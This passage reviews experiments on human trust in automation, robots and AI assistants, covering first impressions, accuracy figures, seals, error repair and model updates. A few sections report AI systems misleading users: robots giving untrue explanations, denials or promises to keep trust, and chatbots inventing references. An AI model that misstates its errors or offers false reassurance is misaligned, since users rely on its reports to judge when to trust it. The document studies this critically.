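Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both reported trust and reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. If trust largely governed reliance, the correlation should be higher. They also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

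Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Does Trust Even Matter?*, found a larger gap between reported trust and behaviour. At the University of Maine, they surveyed 444 people about autonomous vehicles and grouped them by high, moderate or low trust. Overall, respondents trusted human rideshare drivers more than autonomous vehicles. The researchers then brought 72 respondents into the laboratory to choose between a ride in an autonomous vehicle and one with a human driver. Seventy (97%) chose the autonomous vehicle, whatever their trust rating. The researchers attributed this partly to curiosity and the immediate situation.

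The result shows that low trust doesn't always stop people from trying a new technology. It is much weaker evidence about whether trust affects use in general, because a questionnaire can't predict differences in choice when almost everyone chooses the same thing. People probably also assumed that a university wouldn't offer them a dangerous ride. In Mayer and colleagues' theory, even low trust is enough if the perceived risk is lower still. A better test would offer the same people a regular commute in the vehicle, priced so that about half would refuse.

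Poor measurement may explain part of the gap that Patton and Wickens found. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a single yes-or-no choice has a reliability of 0.3, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.31. That is close to the 0.35 that Kopka and colleagues found for a single choice about medical care. Recording many decisions from each person would reduce how much random error lowers the observed correlation.

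People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may express the same attitude as another's 4. This lowers correlations across people but matters less when researchers follow the same person over time. In Lee and Moray's experiments, trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias together explained most of the variation in how operators used automatic controllers.

Measurement error doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between reported trust and behaviour. Lee and See's theory predicts a gap even with perfect measures, because workload, self-confidence and perceived risk also affect what people do. Schemmer and colleagues' results fit this, since explanations seemed to change how often people switched answers but not how much they said they trusted the AI.

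The gap is also a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people what they would do. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the AI systems. But the participants had only read about those systems, and they reported their trust and their intentions in the same sitting. In Kopka and colleagues' study, trust scores had a correlation of 0.35 with whether people actually switched to the AI's advice, which means they accounted for about 12% of the variation.

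## Experiments on first impressions from stated accuracy, reputation and labels

People have some level of trust in an AI system before they first use it. This trust may come from their beliefs about machines in general, an accuracy figure, a description or a certificate on the company's website. Experimenters can isolate these influences by changing what they tell people while keeping the system the same.

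A long-standing concern is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. The students initially thought the aid was trustworthy and reliable, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. High expectations could account for this, since someone who expects 99 right answers in 100 will be disappointed by a system that gets 90, though they might be happy with a colleague who did as well.

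### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy, and told others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. These figures were all true, because the researchers had built a separate model for each. All participants saw the same 40 cases and the same predictions. Halfway through, they learned how many cases they had got right and that the model had got 80% right.

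Stated accuracy mattered much less after this feedback. The table gives the share of the variation between participants that it explained.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How often final answers agreed with the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Before the feedback, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. People who had been told nothing about its accuracy behaved much like those who had been told 60% or 70%, which doesn't fit the idea that people expect near-perfection from any machine. Perhaps they thought predicting romance was harder than detecting a soldier in a slide.

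Participants may have been wrong to care so much less about the stated figure after the feedback. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% on 20 cases is weak evidence against a stated accuracy of 90%. The stated figures came from tests on 500 people. Adding 16 right out of 20 to 450 right out of 500 gives 466 out of 520, or 89.6%, so someone who expected the model to do as well in use as in the tests should barely have changed their mind. But models often do worse in use than in tests, and anyone who suspected this had reason to give their own 20 cases more weight.

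A big enough gap between a model's stated and observed accuracy does justify ignoring the stated figure. A 90% accurate model would score 55% or lower (11 or fewer right out of 20) less than once in 10,000 tries. In a second experiment, with 757 people, Yin and colleagues found that whether participants had first been told 60% or 90% made no detectable difference after they saw the model score 55%, but still made a difference after they saw it score 100%. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, those told 90% followed the model more than those told 50%, even after seeing it score 55%. So experience reduced the influence of the stated figure but did not reliably eliminate it.

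Participants also seemed to compare the model with themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that their trust rose if the model had outscored them, unless it had scored far below its stated accuracy.

### Errors early and errors late

The mathematical models of trust described earlier make different predictions about whether the timing of errors matters. Guo and Yang's running count predicts that the order of successes and errors won't affect final trust, while the memory model that Lebiere and colleagues used predicts lower final trust when the errors come last.

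Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found evidence against both predictions. They showed people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, of which a simulated classifier had labelled 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Participants saw either all the correct labels first or all the incorrect ones first. Of the 111 people in the analysis, about half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

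Trained participants who saw the right labels first gave higher estimates of accuracy at the end, when everyone had seen the same 40 labels. A trust questionnaire at the end gave a less clear result, with an overall effect of order that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Trained participants' average trust over the session was also much higher when the right labels came first, but this comparison is a less fair test and is misleading because participants rated their trust after every five pictures. Someone who just reported the share of labels that had been right so far would have averaged about 80% if the right ones came first and 17% if they came last, even if first impressions had no influence on them.

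Of the 27 trained participants who saw the wrong labels first, eleven said they never trusted the system. One noticed that it had improved a lot but found the earlier mistakes too "scandalous" to forgive.

The order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the system more and overestimated its accuracy either way. They probably couldn't tell which labels were wrong. Errors therefore seem to shape first impressions only when people know enough to notice them, and people who don't are at more risk of trusting the system too much.

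In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 participants searched a mock website for a house that met certain requirements. They did this in three sessions, each two days apart. They could ask an assistant for a suggestion and check it against the requirements. The assistant was either always right or always wrong within a session, and the eight groups covered every possible sequence.

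Among groups with only one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last. Among groups with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference, even when the assistant had started badly. The first result has the same weakness as Nourani and colleagues' averages, because an early high rating that fades slowly raises the average more than a high rating at the end. With roughly 25 people in each group, the study could also have missed moderate differences between the groups with two good sessions. The study is fairly weak evidence that a first session has a lasting effect, at least when people can check the advice.

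A bad start can also lead people to stop looking at an assistant's suggestions. When the assistant was always wrong, the share of people who opened its suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. As in Lee and See's loop, people who stopped opening the suggestions would have missed any improvement.

### Reputation and the word "AI"

People also hear about what a system is like and what it is for. In an experiment described in MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a chatbot offering mental health support. They told one group that it had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being and a third that it was manipulative. According to Scientific American, the third group heard that it would act nice only to sell a service. Half of each group used a chatbot based on the language model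 GPT-3, and the other half a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s.

Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% of those given a neutral description and 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The group told that it was caring also rated the chatbot as more effective at giving mental health advice.

The description changed the conversations as well as how people saw the chatbot. People who thought it was caring wrote more warmly, and it responded more warmly, so they may have rated it higher partly because they had a better conversation. The description had a larger effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, which fits this explanation, though people may also just have found it easier to believe that GPT-3 had motives.

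Results for the label "AI" are mixed. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which players who expected a game to contain adaptive AI had a better experience, though the game had none. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants who thought AI was supporting their computer mouse expected to perform better with it, but they didn't perform better or rate the mouse more highly after using it. One plausible reason is that people know what using a mouse is like and soon notice if nothing has changed. It is harder to tell whether a game is adapting to you or whether advice about your mental health is good, so a reputation may last longer in those cases.

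### Confidence labels on single answers

An accuracy figure describes a system's average performance, but a system can also state its confidence in each answer, which could in principle help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 10 puzzles, whereas people working alone in a pilot study had got about 26% right.

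On eight puzzles the label fitted the advice, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading because these were reversed, and on the other five it was medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels. Participants whose first answer was wrong mostly rejected right advice when it was labelled low confidence. Those whose first answer was right were more likely to switch to wrong advice if it was labelled high confidence.

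Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, but their use of "calibrated" is unusual. Calibration is normally judged across a set of answers. If a system is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and about 90 are right, it is well calibrated despite the errors. Fregosi and colleagues would count its confidence in each wrong answer as miscalibrated. Their participants all used the same AI, whose confidence label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance.

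The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels, which helps when the labels are right. It doesn't show how much better people would do with a well-calibrated system than with a poorly calibrated one, because that would require giving the two systems to different groups. The puzzles also differed between conditions and came in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The first three puzzles included no wrong or misleading advice, which might have made people more willing to believe the labels later.

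Participants rated advice labelled high-confidence as more useful than advice labelled low-confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label fitted the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

When people know both a model's confidence and its accuracy, accuracy seems to matter more. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's confidence affected how accurate people thought it was, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it, especially once they had seen it perform.

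Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes made people's final answers more accurate. This makes sense if people were ignoring too much good advice, but exaggeration would do harm where the AI is often wrong.

### What certificates and audits cover

Most people never see test results for the AI they use. The main AI certificates are a poor substitute because they don't cover how often the answers are right.

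ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks, for example, whether it has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. A company could meet the standard while selling a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, if it managed the resulting risks properly.

The CE marking under the EU's AI Act indicates that a particular high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which can vary with the system's purpose. For most of the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, developers assess their own systems, though some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is no evidence on how the public responds to the marking.

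Audits can be even narrower. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A tool that picked applicants at random would do very well on this comparison, even though it would be useless for finding good employees.

### Whether seals improve calibration

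Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. In the survey, a label increased people's trust in AI and willingness to use it, with larger effects when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but less so worries about the system's performance.

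Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) got a less positive result in their online experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* Seals generally didn't affect trust, though trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. The two results may not conflict, since the labels, issuers and systems all differed.

Neither result shows that seals improve calibration, because that depends on whether better systems are more likely to have them. Suppose there are 100 systems, half of them right 90% of the time and half right 70%, and that 45 of the better systems and 15 of the worse ones have a seal. On average, systems with a seal are right 85% of the time and those without, 72.5%. A user who knew this should trust systems with a seal more than those without. If seals were equally common among better and worse systems, both averages would be 80%, and trusting a system more because of its seal would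 be a mistake.

A seal could raise trust by the same amount in both cases, because people usually don't know how closely it tracks performance. Stated accuracy had this kind of effect in Yin and colleagues' first experiment, where people followed the model more when they heard a higher accuracy figure, though its predictions were exactly the same. A good test of seals would put the same seal on better and worse systems, let people use them, and measure how quickly trust in the worse ones fell.

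An accuracy figure for similar questions would be more useful than a seal to someone deciding whether to follow an answer. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. But those instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, so a rejected job applicant may never see them.

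## Experiments on trust after errors, apologies and model updates

Accuracy figures and seals influence trust most before people have seen a system work. After that, trust changes with each success and failure, and researchers can track it by asking people to rate their trust after every trial.

### How trust moves from one answer to the next

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, by Yang (who developed the Beta model with Guo) and her colleagues, describes three regularities in such ratings. Each rating depends on the one before (continuity). A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it (negativity bias). An average person's ratings level off after enough experience with the same system (stabilisation).

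One experiment tested the negativity bias with a memory game. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, then saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to say which one in each pair they had seen before. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final choice was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

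| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In comparable cases, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Some of this difference follows from arithmetic rather than from bias against the aid. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and someone's trust in it has levelled off. Over 40 trials, that person's trust will rise about 32 times and fall about 8 times. The rises and falls have to cancel out, so each fall must be about four times as large as each rise. This would happen even if the person weighed the evidence perfectly, because a failure is more surprising than a success when you expect the aid to be right most of the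 time.

The final level of trust is therefore a better sign of bias than the size of each change. After the last trial, trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. Each average is below the aid's reliability, which is consistent with people giving failures some extra weight. But trust ratings aren't direct estimates of accuracy, so this is only weak evidence of undertrust.

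*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a similar pattern among people using driving automation. Their trust rose gradually while the automation worked well, dropped sharply once they saw that it was imperfect, and recovered gradually if no more errors followed.

### Which errors cost most

In the memory game, people lost the most trust in the aid (5.0 points) when they gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one. They lost less (3.7 points) when they ignored the aid's wrong answer and kept their own right one. Yang and her colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid made the same kind of error in both cases. Surprise may also explain the difference, because people who overruled the aid probably doubted that recommendation already and would have been less surprised to learn that it was wrong.

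A mistake can reduce trust even when the outcome is good. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor failed to notice that a course was invalid, and either the advisor or an AI assistant later caught the mistake. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, but those who saw the mistake trusted the advisor less. Correcting the mistake didn't increase trust in the AI. Perhaps the students saw checking as the AI's job, or held the advisor responsible for the schedule.

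Errors on easy tasks also seem especially damaging to trust. Trust in Yang's aid fell slightly more when the person had got the answer right alone, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had earlier reported that failures on tasks people find easy undermine trust in automated aids. It's natural to infer that something which fails at easy tasks will fail at hard ones too, an inference that is fairly reliable for people but less so for a language model, which may miscount the letters in a word and then write a working program.

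The experiments on first impressions suggested that early errors can do lasting damage to trust, at least when people can notice them. For alarms, it also matters whether the error is a false alarm or a miss. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that misses mainly made people less willing to relax while the alarm was silent. False alarms also had this effect, and made people less willing to respond when the alarm sounded. One reason may be that false alarms are easier to notice than missed faults.

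False statements by language models can also go unnoticed, and people who do notice them vary widely in how they react. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey in which 49% of participants said that such errors had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the last group apparently hadn't known that language models make things up until the survey showed them an example. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, because someone who already expected occasional errors learns little from seeing one.

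### Where successes count for more

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found conditions in which an AI's successes changed people's trust more than its failures did. They showed 200 people an AI's answers to a visual puzzle, along with its stated confidence in each. Participants couldn't solve the puzzle themselves, so they had to use the confidence figure alone to judge whether each answer was right. They learned immediately whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence figures were generally too high for one group and too low for another.

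Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which baseline trust, a person's tendency to believe the AI whatever its stated confidence, changes after each answer:

new baseline = old baseline + learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the expectation is how likely the person thought the AI was to be right. The learning rate can differ after right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones.

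Suppose someone using the underconfident AI thinks it has a 65% chance of being right. A right answer raises the baseline by 0.51 × 0.35, or 0.18, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.14 × 0.65, or 0.09. The right answer changes the baseline about twice as much, even though it was less surprising.

This is a sensible way to learn, because if an AI keeps giving right answers while stating low confidence, its successes show that it is better than it claims. When the confidence figures were accurate, the two learning rates were closer together. The extra weight people give to failures may therefore depend on which outcomes give them new information, and is probably not a fixed feature of how they judge machines. However, the learning rates are estimates from a model, and participants could earn only a cent per correct judgement. People may weigh failures more heavily when the stakes are higher, such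 as when a chatbot has misled them about a medicine.

### Systems that get better or worse

All of these systems had a fixed reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Trust With Increasing and Decreasing Reliability*, changed it gradually. They asked 98 people to judge whether each of 300 images was mostly blue or mostly orange, with the colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. An automated aid recommended an answer for each image. For one group, its reliability rose from 50% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points every 50 images, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%.

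Trust fell after some delay in the group whose aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid got better. Rittenberg and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which the aid's reliability started at 70% and improved to 100%, and trust rose before levelling off. They suggest that developers should not release systems that will improve with use until they are about 70% reliable, so that users don't dismiss them.

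But participants never found out which of their answers were right, and the colours were so evenly matched that they could hardly judge for themselves. The first group may not have forgiven the aid's early errors, or may have been unable to tell that it had improved. Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested this in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* by telling 80 people the right answer after every image. People who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability.

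People could understandably miss each separate step, since a rise from 60% to 70% means about five more right answers in 50, and chance alone will often shift the count by three or four. A change from 50% to 100% is much harder to miss. People may have missed it because they had already made up their minds. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, found that people judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence.

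In another follow-up, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people answer before and after seeing the aid's recommendation, without feedback. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid got worse. When people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse, with the rate changing by very roughly 10 to 15 percentage points over the session. They conclude in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* that dependence on a system can change independently of trust in it.

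This may be right, but the same pattern could appear even if people didn't respond to the aid's reliability. A participant who is right 70% of the time alone might be less sure of her wrong answers, and so switch to the aid's answer in 60% of disagreements where she was wrong and 40% of those where she was right. When the aid is 50% reliable, she is wrong in 30% of their disagreements, so she switches in 46% overall. When the aid is perfect, she is wrong in every disagreement and switches in 60%, a rise of 14 points with no change in her opinion of the aid.

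### The robot that had already failed

People sometimes follow a machine that has just failed in front of them. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" lead each volunteer to a conference room. The robot guided half of the 26 volunteers in the main study badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes it entering the wrong room and going in circles before reaching the right one.

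While each volunteer sat reading an article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had both come in through. All 26 volunteers followed the robot.

The researchers then tested other failures on small groups. Some volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Only errors during the emergency itself deterred people, and even then some went where the robot pointed, towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

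In earlier computer simulations, people mostly stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of a realistic emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. Volunteers might have realised they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

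These possibilities make the study better evidence about reliance than about trust. Since everyone in the main study followed the robot, their choices can't show whether its earlier failure had lowered their trust. They also weren't obviously foolish to follow it, because a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still have information about where the fire is. The volunteers who headed for the dark room are harder to defend, because they could see that it was a bad way out.

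### What a repair would have to do

After an error, a system can apologise, explain what went wrong, deny that it was at fault or promise to do better. Researchers usually count such a message as successful if trust goes back up, but this doesn't show that the trust is deserved. It can be if the person had lost more trust than the error justified, or if someone has fixed the fault. Otherwise, the message makes the person more willing to rely on a system that is as likely to fail as before.

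Much of this work draws on a study of trust between people, *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* by Peter Kim and colleagues (2004), which distinguished violations of competence from violations of integrity. Participants judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either because she didn't know the rules or on purpose. An apology repaired trust better when the accusation was about competence, and a denial worked better when it was about integrity. The usual explanation is that competent people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage to trust, whereas people assume that someone who cheats once is dishonest.

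Most errors by AI systems look like failures of competence, which would favour apologies. But whether an error counts as a failure of competence depends on how people see it. For example, a user who finds that a chatbot has invented a reference may feel that it lied.

Later studies disagree about whether a machine should take the blame for its errors. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot repaired trust best by attributing its failure to outside causes. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which robots kept more trust by accepting responsibility. It also cites Kim and Song, who found that humanlike systems did better when they blamed themselves and machinelike ones when they blamed their surroundings.

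Esterwood and Robert (2023) had a robot co-worker make several mistakes and follow each one with an apology, an explanation, a denial or a promise. None of the four restored people's view of the robot to what it had been before the first mistake, and denials did worst. This seems good for calibration, because a robot that keeps making mistakes deserves less trust than it had at the start, however well it apologises.

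### Robots that explain, apologise and deny

Webb and colleagues studied a case where the robot had done nothing wrong. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when they called because it was helping someone else leave the building, which the player couldn't see. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate.

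The explanation made little difference to the initial drop in trust. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it. A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, showed much less benefit. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it.

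This is close to the best case for trust repair. The explanation was true and gave players a good reason to think the robot was still working in their interest, so the restored trust was deserved. But the players could not check the explanation, and a robot that made up the evacuee would presumably have regained just as much trust.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44% of the lost trust when the task was fetching materials and 38% when it was gathering information. Most of the recovery came from questionnaire items about how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This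 difference seems reasonable, because an apology is some evidence that a robot can report its failures but hardly any that it will succeed next time.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of message, with a robot giving one after each failure. Each participant chose whether to send the robot on its own or steer it by hand in 60 simulated hospital deliveries. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made on its own. The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low, and estimated how often it switched between the two.

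| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |

Denial preserved high trust best, unlike in Esterwood and Robert's study. One difference is that each delivery here used a robot with a different name, so nobody heard the same robot deny repeated failures. The estimates are also rough because they come from 16 people, who can have seen only about 60 failures with each kind of message. The gap between 10% and 4% may reflect just a few cases.

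The scoring shows whether the trust was deserved. Participants gained 50 points when a robot they had sent on its own succeeded and lost 100 when it failed. Steering by hand always earned 30. A robot with a 75% success rate therefore earned, on average,

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

which is 17.5 fewer than steering by hand. To be worth sending, it would have had to succeed about 87% of the time. So every message that kept trust high encouraged people to make a choice that cost them points. The long explanations and the promises were also untrue, since they told people that the fault wouldn't recur or that someone was fixing it, while the success rate stayed at 75% throughout. Mangalindan and colleagues themselves advise against using denial to shift blame from a robot that is really at fault.

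### Chatbots that say sorry

Chatbots apologise readily when users point out an error. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between apologies in short scripted conversations. The chatbot had made a biased assumption about a woman's career, invented a reference or got a reservation time wrong. The apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", one that focused on the user's feelings and one that explained the error.

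People generally preferred apologies that explained the error. When the chatbot had made a biased assumption, they preferred the apology that acknowledged feelings, and when it had invented a reference, they had no clear preference. The study measured which apology people liked, but not whether they trusted the chatbot or relied on it afterwards. The chatbot also corrected its error in every script, and the correction may matter more to a real user than the wording of the apology.

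A chatbot's explanation of why it made an error is also generated text, and it may be wrong. Its promise not to repeat the error usually has no effect beyond the conversation, because an ordinary chat doesn't retrain the model. A user who gets an apology for one invented reference still has reason to check the next one. Telling users which kinds of question tend to produce such errors would do more to calibrate their trust.

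### When a better version makes the team worse

People who work with an AI for long enough may learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make this knowledge outdated. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version of the AI can therefore make the person and the AI perform worse as a team.

They measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

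compatibility = questions both versions get right / questions the old version gets right

Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI 100 questions, 80 about adults' medicines and 20 about children's. She has learned that the AI is bad at children's medicines, so she looks those up in a reference book and gets 19 of the 20 right. For adults' medicines, she follows the AI. The table compares two possible updates that would each raise the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

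| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on adults' medicines | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| AI right on children's medicines | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| AI right overall | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Old right answers kept | | 80 of 80 | 69 of 80 |
| Compatibility score | | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pharmacist and AI right together | 95 | 98 | 87 |

After update B, the AI gets 5 more answers right, but the pharmacist and the AI together get 8 more wrong. The pharmacist still looks up children's medicines, where the AI is now much better, and still follows the AI on adults' medicines, where it is now worse.

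Relearning wouldn't help the pharmacist much. Update B is right 85% of the time on both kinds of medicine, so she no longer has a simple way to tell which answers to check. If she looked up 20 questions at random, she would still get about 87 right. The compatibility score doesn't distinguish outdated habits from errors that have become harder to predict. It also gives every lost answer the same weight. If an update lost only the four right answers about children's medicines, its score would drop to 0.95, but the pharmacist's results wouldn't change, because she looks those up anyway.

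A related paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019), tested the idea in an online game. Players could accept an AI's recommendation or work out the answer themselves at some cost, and they gradually learned which cases the AI got wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. Players did better if the new AI's errors fitted the pattern they had learned, and worse if it made new kinds of errors.

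Ordinary retraining does nothing to prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues found that standard methods produced incompatible updates on data from three high-stakes domains. They suggest penalising a new model more heavily for errors that the old one didn't make. This gives up some accuracy for compatibility, and a developer can choose how much. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the penalty to each user, which improved the trade-off on average, though the size of the improvement varied widely between users.

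The compatibility score is harder to interpret for language models because they may answer the same question differently each time. A model that gets each question right in 90% of attempts would score only about 0.90 when compared with itself. Measuring the compatibility of a new version therefore requires knowing how consistent the old one was.

Users notice when a company replaces a model they are used to. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew older models. Within days it brought back one of them, GPT-4o, for paying subscribers because so many users had complained. Many of the complaints were about the new model's manner, so they don't show whether people made more mistakes with it. Complaints are a poor measure of that in any case, because users don't complain about errors they don't notice. A better measure would be the accuracy of users' decisions before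 and after the update.

Li and Steyvers's experiment gives some idea of how well people can relearn. For one group, the AI was more often right when its confidence was low, the opposite of what people expect. The group's accuracy in judging its answers rose from 42% in the first 10 trials to 69% in the last 10, but 44% of participants in the group never really learned the pattern. They had immediate feedback on every answer and only one pattern to learn. Someone whose chatbot changes suddenly usually has neither advantage and may not know it has changed.

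## Experiments on how style and accuracy affect trust in language models

Chatbot users seldom get feedback on each answer or see an accuracy figure, so they mostly have to judge an answer by its text. Researchers have tested how well people can do this and which features of the text influence them.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, so researchers can often calculate the probability the model gave its own answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with users' estimates. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

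In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

The researchers scored these estimates in two ways. For *calibration error*, they grouped the estimates into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between the confidence in each band and the share of answers that were right. If people were 90% confident in 100 answers and 65 were right, the gap for that band would be 0.25. For *discrimination*, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

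| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
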